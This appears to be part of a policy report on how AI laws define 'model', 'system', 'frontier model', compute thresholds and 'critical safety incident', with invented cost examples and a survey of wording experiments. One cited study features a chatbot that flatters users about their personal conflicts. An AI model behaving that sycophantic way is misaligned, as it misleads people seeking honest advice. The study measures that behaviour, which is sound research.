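It is harder to say whether filters belong to the model or the system. The paper's tables suggest that a filter with trained parameters may be part of the model, but its discussion of EU law treats output filters as part of the system. Calling a trained filter a second model within the same system would be more consistent. Companies don't clearly separate models from systems either. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 but a "system card" for GPT-4, while Google DeepMind's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro also describes safety filtering in the product. The card's safety results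 may not apply to products built on Gemini 3 Pro without those filters.

The AlienChat convictions in China and Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT show why the distinction between a model and its use matters. AlienChat's developers argued that the ability to write sexual content was inherent in the model, which came from another company, and that their app merely exposed it. The Shanghai court looked instead at the developers' choices, including the instructions they gave the model and how they set its safety constraints. The developers appealed.

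In the Italian case, the problem was in the model because the disputed personal data had already influenced its parameters. Sun and colleagues would assign training data to the model and data that a chatbot looks up while running to the system. OpenAI was responsible for both the model and the system. If a separate company had run the service, it could have added notices and deleted its own records but could not have removed anything from the parameters.

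### What each choice brings into view

Policymakers can judge the model, the system, the use or the developer, and each choice suggests different remedies.

| What the rule is about | Remedies it suggests | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Tests before release, training to refuse, removing dangerous data, protecting the weights | Harmful uses of harmless-looking output |
| System | Filters, limits on access and tools, monitoring of accounts | Copies that people run themselves |
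| Use | Rules for hospitals and banks, email scanning, laws against fraud | Harm that occurs before anyone puts the model to use |
| Developer | Audits, security standards, internal controls, incident reporting | Small developers, outside testers and later users |

The best place to defend against phishing is probably where the email arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, which work whether a person or a model wrote the message. These tools can examine the link or attachment, which the model never received. But such defences impose costs on the rest of society while developers keep the profits. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers have a moral responsibility to bear some of these costs, but say that no legal tool exists to make them do so.

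The choice also affects how hard companies look for problems. A developer that finds its model giving out dangerous information can train it to stop, and so has a reason to search. But if it finds that criminals could use the model's ordinary abilities in a hacking operation, it may not be able to fix the problem by changing the model, and would have to admit that it was releasing the model anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want outsiders to lead this kind of testing. They also want testers to stop asking whether anyone can misuse a model, since the answer is always yes, and to give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do.

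In 2025, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed entity-based regulation for frontier AI, in which rules apply to large developers as organisations instead of to particular models or uses. Bank regulation is a precedent, since supervisors examine how a bank manages its risks as well as the loans it makes. US state laws are already partly entity-based because they use revenue to decide which developers have the heaviest duties.

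Brundage and colleagues, who include Ball and Ramakrishnan, give the main argument for looking at the whole company. They warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one component and draws a conclusion about the whole. Risk also depends on a company's hardware, security and decision-making, and a model can do harm without reaching a customer. In OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, for example, the harm came from an internal test, so a review of the finished product would have come too late. An audit of how the company isolated its tests might have found the weakness.

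An entity-based rule would also avoid some arguments about whether a model is above a compute threshold or whether a filter is part of the model. But it would miss a small company with one dangerous, specialized model, and it couldn't control what people do with weights after a developer releases them.

A law aimed at developers could also miss the people who test models for them. AISI's incident happened at a government institute, and an outside evaluator's mistake led to the three cases Anthropic found in its own logs. The law could address many such cases by requiring developers to agree on secure test conditions with an evaluator before handing over a model with its safeguards switched off.

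## How to judge whether a safety concept serves decisions well

A definition can work well for one decision and badly for another. Training compute is a sensible way to choose which companies must send paperwork to a regulator, but it would be a poor way for a hospital to choose a model. It is therefore more useful to ask how well a concept serves a particular decision than whether it is good in general. Six questions cover most of what went wrong in the cases so far:

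1. Does the concept pick out what the decision is about? California wanted early news of emerging risks, but its definition of a critical safety incident mostly picks out harm that has already happened.
2. Can the people bound by it tell whether it applies to them? A developer can calculate training compute in advance, but can't easily tell whether its model "displays significant generality".
3. How far is its proxy from the harm? The number of operations in a training run stands in for what a model can do, which stands in for the damage it might cause.
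4. Can people game it, can it go out of date, and who may update it? Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 fell below California's threshold, which only the legislature can lower.
5. Which harms and remedies does it hide? A company can assess every "systemic risk" on the EU code's main list without asking what would happen if all hospitals lost the same model at once.
6. Do people use it for decisions it wasn't made for? President Biden's order used 10^26 operations as a placeholder, and three states later wrote the number into law.

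### Where the questions come from

Several of the questions are practical versions of Carnap's requirements. If similarity means doing the same job, as Quine read it, a legal term meets that requirement by picking out the cases the law is about. Exactness and simplicity help people tell whether a rule applies to them, and a fruitful safety concept would help officials notice harms and remedies they might otherwise miss. Carnap had little reason to think about gaming because scientific concepts describe things like planets, which can't react to a definition the way companies do when they change their products to escape one.

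*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019), by Jonas Schuett, sets out six requirements for a legal definition. It must not be over-inclusive or under-inclusive, and it must be precise and understandable. It should also be flexible and practicable, meaning people can apply it with little effort. The Institute for Law & AI mentions another requirement, that developers should be able to tell whether a definition will cover a model before they deploy it, and ideally before they build it.

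Sun and colleagues combine advice on legal drafting with ISO 704, an international standard for defining technical terms. Under ISO 704, a definition first gives the broader category and then the features that set the concept apart. "A foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations" has this form. For legal use, Sun and colleagues add that an official without technical training should be able to apply the definition from its text alone, and each part should correspond to something people can observe or document.

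The questions about proxies and updating come mainly from *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*. It says definitions drift from their purpose partly because of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when people treat it as a target. A developer wanting to avoid California's rules could aim for 9.9 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold, and compute would then be a worse indicator of which companies had the most capable models.

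The question about reuse comes more from the cases than from any drafting guide. For instance, the OECD deliberately left liability out of its definition of an AI system, and the EU then adapted that definition for a law that assigns duties.

### When exactness conflicts with fit

No definition can do well on all six questions, because some of them conflict. The most common conflict is between making a rule exact and making it fit its purpose. From 1960 to 2007, American airline pilots had to stop flying at 60. The rule was easy to apply, but it grounded some pilots who were still fit to fly. A rule that grounded "any pilot whose age makes flying unsafe" would have fitted its purpose much better, but airlines and pilots would have argued about it constantly.

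When a legislature defines dangerous AI by capabilities instead of compute, or by risk instead of capabilities, the definition is closer to the harm, but it is usually harder for a company to know whether it is covered.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) discusses "effective compute", which adjusts the number of training operations for improvements in algorithms. If a developer's methods get twice as much out of each operation as the methods of a reference year, 6 × 10^25 operations count as 1.2 × 10^26. This would catch some efficient models that a threshold based on unadjusted operations misses. But someone has to estimate how efficient the methods are, and the developer knows far more about them than the regulator does.

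Sun and colleagues faced the conflict in their own work and settled on two definitions. Their conceptual definition describes an AI model as the reasoning or knowledge core of a system, which makes inferences from inputs to produce outputs. Their operational definition covers only trained parameters and their architecture. A program built from hand-written rules could therefore be an AI model only under the conceptual definition. They acknowledge that the operational definition is narrower and will become outdated sooner, but it is much easier to apply. They would use the conceptual definition to guide updates to the operational one.

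This is a good arrangement, and legislators could copy it by stating a category's purpose next to the number that currently defines it. A court or agency could then see when the number no longer served that purpose.

The drafting criteria also conflict. Sun and colleagues want legal definitions to describe what a technology does instead of how it works, so that new methods don't make them obsolete. They also want each element to be something people can document. A compute threshold is easy to document, but it describes how a developer made a model. A definition could instead describe what the model does, such as "able to help a novice make a biological weapon", but company records can't establish whether that is true of a model.

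Guidance on definitions also conflicts over lists. ISO 704 rejects definitions that only list examples, while legal drafting manuals recommend adding examples and exceptions to prevent disputes. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk has a general part, about the size of the harm, and a closed list of three ways a model might cause it. The list gives companies certainty, but a disaster that a model caused in a fourth way would fall outside the definition.

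A policy can reduce the conflict by specifying exactly who it covers and being less exact about what they must do. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) compare specific rules with broad principles such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure". Rules give companies more certainty and are easier to enforce than principles, but they go out of date faster and encourage box-ticking. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, under close supervision, and moving towards rules as regulators learn more. They assume that regulators still know too little to write good detailed rules and that large developers can cope with some uncertainty.

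That advice suits duties better than definitions of scope. A company that knows a law applies to it can discuss with the regulator what "safe" requires, but one that is unsure may never contact the regulator. SB 53 roughly follows this division, with an exact threshold for coverage and a fairly open duty to write and follow a safety framework.

### Who may change a definition, and how fast

If a definition is exact, somebody will have to update it. A statute has more democratic legitimacy than an agency's regulation and is harder to challenge in court, but it is much harder to amend. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes a common compromise, in which the legislature writes a general definition and an agency fills in the details.

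The agency needs authority to change the measure as well as the number. American controls on computer exports relied on operations per second, which eventually became obsolete as a measure, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best. But Congress can't give an agency unlimited discretion, because a very broad grant of power may conflict with constitutional limits on delegating lawmaking.

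Congress can speed up updates by shortening the public comment period or setting a deadline for the final rule. Agencies can sometimes skip steps themselves. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, waived the usual 30-day wait before a rule on selling advanced AI chips to China took effect. But a shorter comment period gives the public less time to point out mistakes and hold officials to account. Faster updates also give companies less certainty, because the threshold may change during a long training run.

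The reviewer also needs the right instructions. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, part of SB 53, orders an annual review meant to keep "frontier model" applying to foundation models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". By that standard the threshold failed in 2026, when models that advanced the frontier fell below it. But the standard is relative to other models and doesn't include danger. A reviewer who applied it correctly could still leave out an older model that anyone can download and use to make a weapon.

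### A worked example

Choosing between an exact rule and a broad one means deciding which mistakes matter more. As an invented example, suppose there are 20 models, 5 of them dangerous, and a legislature is considering three definitions.

| Rule | Models covered | Dangerous models covered | Share of dangerous models caught | Share of covered models that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 2/5 = 40% | 2/6 = 33% |
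| B | 14 | 5 | 5/5 = 100% | 5/14 = 36% |
| C | 8 | 4 | 4/5 = 80% | 4/8 = 50% |

Rule B is the most over-inclusive, since it covers nine harmless models. Rule A is the most under-inclusive, since it misses three dangerous ones. Let each needless coverage cost 1 unit and each missed dangerous model cost m units. The total costs are:

- Rule A: 3m + 4
- Rule B: 9
- Rule C: m + 4

Rule A costs more than Rule C whenever a miss costs anything at all, so the legislature can reject it without settling any question of values. But the choice between Rules B and C depends on m, the cost of a miss. Rule B costs 9 and Rule C costs m + 4, so Rule B is cheaper if m is above 5, Rule C is cheaper if m is below 5, and they cost the same if m is exactly 5.

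If m is 2, Rule B costs 9 and Rule C costs 6. If m is 10, Rule B still costs 9 but Rule C costs 14. Rule B is then the better choice even though it makes nine mistakes and Rule C makes only five. The legislature can't find the best definition by counting mistakes, because it also has to decide how many harmless models it is willing to burden in order to catch one more dangerous one. That is a value judgement, and people with the same evidence may disagree about it. (If m is below 1, the cheapest option is to cover nothing, which costs 5m.)

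The value of m also depends on what the law requires of covered companies. Suppose it requires only a report that costs $1 million to prepare, and each report on a dangerous model prevents $10 million of harm on average. Then m is 10, and the broad Rule B is better. If the law instead requires an audit that costs $15 million and prevents $30 million of harm, m is 2, and Rule C is better. It is therefore risky to attach heavier duties to a definition written for a reporting duty, even if the models and their dangers haven't changed.

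It also explains why Koessler and colleagues would use compute only as an initial filter. Suppose a regulator uses Rule B to choose 14 models for testing and applies the full duties only to those the tests find dangerous. If a test costs a fifth as much as covering a model needlessly, testing all 14 costs 2.8. If the test is perfect, 2.8 is the total cost, which is lower than under any of the three rules. If the test overlooks one dangerous model, the total is m + 2.8, which is still lower than under Rule C, and lower than under Rule B if m is below 6.2.

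Regulators don't know which models are dangerous, so they have to rely on estimates, and companies have an incentive to estimate low. Koessler and colleagues note that setting an acceptable level of risk also requires deciding how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of precautions should count, and how to handle uncertainty. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to make these decisions.

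Some other industries make these judgments openly. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators consider a member of the public's annual risk of death from a single plant unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. For risks between two such limits, many industries apply the principle that operators must keep reducing the risk until further precautions would cost "grossly" more than they are worth. The word "grossly" has much the same effect as a high value of m. A threshold of 10^26 operations also implies a judgment about how many needless reports are worth collecting to catch one dangerous model, but the people who adopted it never had to state that judgment.

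### Whether wording changes people's judgements

The question about hidden harms assumes that a concept affects what people notice. Legal definitions clearly do, because a company doesn't have to report what the definition leaves out. It is harder to know whether a word also changes how people think.

*Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2019) compares how AI researchers define AI with how it is defined in 40 policy documents, published between 2017 and 2019 by governments, companies and non-profits. Of the 18 researchers who wrote a definition, 72% described AI as reasoning correctly or achieving goals, without comparing it to people. In a second survey, 65% of 86 researchers preferred definitions of that kind. In the policy documents, 57% of definitions compared AI with human thought or behaviour. Fifteen of the documents made recommendations about AI without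 defining it.

Four in five researchers agreed that automatic number-plate cameras use AI, but earlier work in Seattle had found that city employees did not think of them that way. An official who shared the employees' view could easily leave these cameras out of an inventory of the city's AI, even though the police were using them on real people.

Krafft and colleagues suggested that humanlike definitions of AI turn policymakers' attention towards future threats. They didn't test this, and they couldn't have shown it by comparing researchers' survey answers with published documents. Later events count against a simple version of the idea, because EU policymakers evidently worried about future machines without using a humanlike definition. Krafft and colleagues had recommended the OECD's definition, which describes a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions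 and doesn't mention human likeness. The EU later based its own definition on the OECD's, but its code of practice made loss of control one of four risks that developers must always assess.

Experiments can test the effect of a word more directly, by giving people the same system under different names. Langer and colleagues did this in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021), in two studies with 397 and 622 people. The term used for a decision-making system changed how much people trusted it and how fair they thought it was, but not their ratings of procedural justice (whether the way of reaching decisions was just) or of the system's ability compared with a human's. Two studies of attitudes to the same technology might therefore disagree only because one called it an algorithm and the other called it AI.

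Descriptions seem to have less consistent effects. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) showed 954 people pairs of fictional products, such as two online health services. One description in each pair used humanlike language, such as saying the software could "know" or "decide" something, and the other used plain language. Participants chose the product they would trust more, or the one they thought would give better results. Overall, they were no more likely to choose the product with the humanlike description.

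Some products were exceptions. In the first survey, when recommendation software or a personal assistant was described in humanlike language as able to think, people chose that product about 57% of the time as the one they would trust for themselves. Inie and colleagues conclude that the type of product, combined with the type of humanlike language, matters more than whether the language is humanlike. People had to choose between two products, so the study couldn't show whether they would trust either one.

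In the most relevant experiment for safety labels, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that tended to flatter them. Some saw no label, some saw a label saying only that the chatbot was an AI, and others saw one of two warnings, about flattery or about its effects. The basic label made no detectable difference. The two warnings lowered people's moral trust in the chatbot by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations. Even the larger drop is small. A randomly chosen person who saw that warning would have less moral trust in the chatbot than a randomly chosen person who saw no label about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the warning had no effect.

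The warnings did little to change how much the chatbot's advice swayed people. A regulator that surveyed users' trust might think the warnings had worked, even though users still followed the advice. People who choose safety terms should worry about the same problem, since a new word can change what people say about a technology without changing what they do.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, came closer to measuring effects on policy. They gave 2,142 Americans either positive or negative messages about AI's effects on the environment. The positive messages lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies for adopting AI. But participants read different claims about AI, which gave them reasons to change their minds. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on extinction headlines also varied the content of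 the message, so neither study shows what would happen if only the name changed.

The experiments suggest that a name can slightly change ratings of trust and fairness, and may affect behaviour and policy even less. None of them tested legislators or regulators, who know more than most survey participants and face more pressure from lobbyists, and none compared "AI safety" with "AI security". Researchers could test this directly and cheaply by describing the same institute to two groups of officials, using "safety" for one group and "security" for the other, and asking each group to divide £100 million between research on bias, cyberattacks and loss of control.

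### Why a word's effect on policy is hard to measure

Outside experiments, people usually choose a word because they already want a certain policy. As another invented example, suppose 20 governments each have an AI safety institute. Ten want to end their institutes' research on bias, and all ten do. Eight of those ten also rename their institutes "security institutes". The other ten governments want to keep the research and do so, but two of them make the same name change.

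| | Ended research on bias | Kept it |
|---|---|---|
| Renamed the institute | 8 | 2 |
| Kept the old name | 2 | 8 |

The new name had no effect on whether institutes dropped the research. Every government did what it already wanted to do, and its choice of name mostly reflected that. But an observer would find that 80% of the renamed institutes dropped the research, compared with 20% of the others, and might well conclude that the new name had caused the difference. To discover that it hadn't, the observer would have to know what each government wanted before it chose a name, and governments don't always reveal that.

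Real cases are harder to judge, because there are far fewer of them and the motives overlap. In September 2023 the British government described frontier AI as models that could severely threaten public safety, closely following the description used by researchers who wanted governments to regulate such models. By May 2024 it was defining the term by comparison with the most advanced models. The earlier description may have persuaded ministers to focus on catastrophic risks, or ministers who were already worried may have picked a description that suited them, or both.

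The direct legal effects of a definition are much easier to identify. One can apply two definitions to the same event and see whether the legal result changes. SB 1047's wording would probably have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, provided the models were above the compute threshold, while California's officials read SB 53 as not requiring it. The attack is the same in both cases, so any difference in the duty to report comes from the text. The interests behind the text still matter, since opponents of SB 53 wanted narrower duties and got them through the definition. The definition will keep its effect after they have moved on to other bills.

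Definitions that outlive the interests behind them are useful evidence that a definition can itself affect policy. California's legislators kept the compute threshold from Biden's order after Trump had revoked the order, probably in part because a familiar number is easier to defend than a new one. If Biden's officials had chosen a placeholder of 10^25, the states might well have copied that instead, and most of the 2026 debate about missed models would have concerned different models.

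Researchers could also check whether developers change their behaviour near a threshold. Developers have no technical reason to stop training at exactly 10^26 operations, so if many models used slightly less than that and very few used slightly more, it would be strong evidence that companies were planning around the law. McCandlish's disclosure isn't evidence of this, since some of Anthropic's models were far below the threshold. Other companies would have to disclose their figures too before researchers could test this across the industry.

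### The eight cases compared

| Term | Who defined it | Purpose | Proxy | Main omission | How it can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "AI safety" | Researchers worried about extinction, around 2015 | To make their concern look legitimate by widening the field | A project's stated aim | Ethical questions that aren't about preventing harm | Gradually, through usage |
| The institutes' new names | British and American ministers, then the White House | To announce new priorities | A published list of tasks | Bias | By a government announcement |
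| "General-purpose AI model" | The EU's Parliament and Council | To put duties on the makers of models | 10^23 operations and the kind of output | Narrow models | The Commission can revise its guidelines, but the definition needs a new law |
| "Systemic risk" | EU legislators, then the drafters of the code | To give the most capable models stricter duties | 10^25 operations | Many services failing together because they share a model | The Commission can change the threshold unless Parliament or the Council objects |
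| "Frontier model" | Researchers, AI companies and the British government | To decide which models need testing and safety plans | Rank compared with other models | Older and specialized models | Each organisation can write its own definition |
| The 10^26 threshold | Biden's officials, then state legislators | To make coverage predictable | Training compute | Capable models trained efficiently | By a vote of each state's legislature |
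| "Critical safety incident" | California's legislators | To tell the state about serious events | Mostly death, injury or $1 billion of damage | Near misses | By a vote of the legislature, with no required review |
| "Model safety" | Developers and the designers of tests | To compare and improve models before release | Test scores | Who uses a model, and for what | Testers can adopt new tests at any time |

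The cases differ most in who can revise the term. A research group can replace a safety test within weeks, and a minister can rename an institute in a speech, but changing what counts as a critical safety incident takes an Act of California's legislature. Terms that create legal duties are generally harder to change than terms that only guide research, even though errors in them have more serious consequences. The EU's threshold for systemic risk is a partial exception, because the Commission can change it without a new Act. California's Department of Technology can only recommend a different figure for the state's own threshold.
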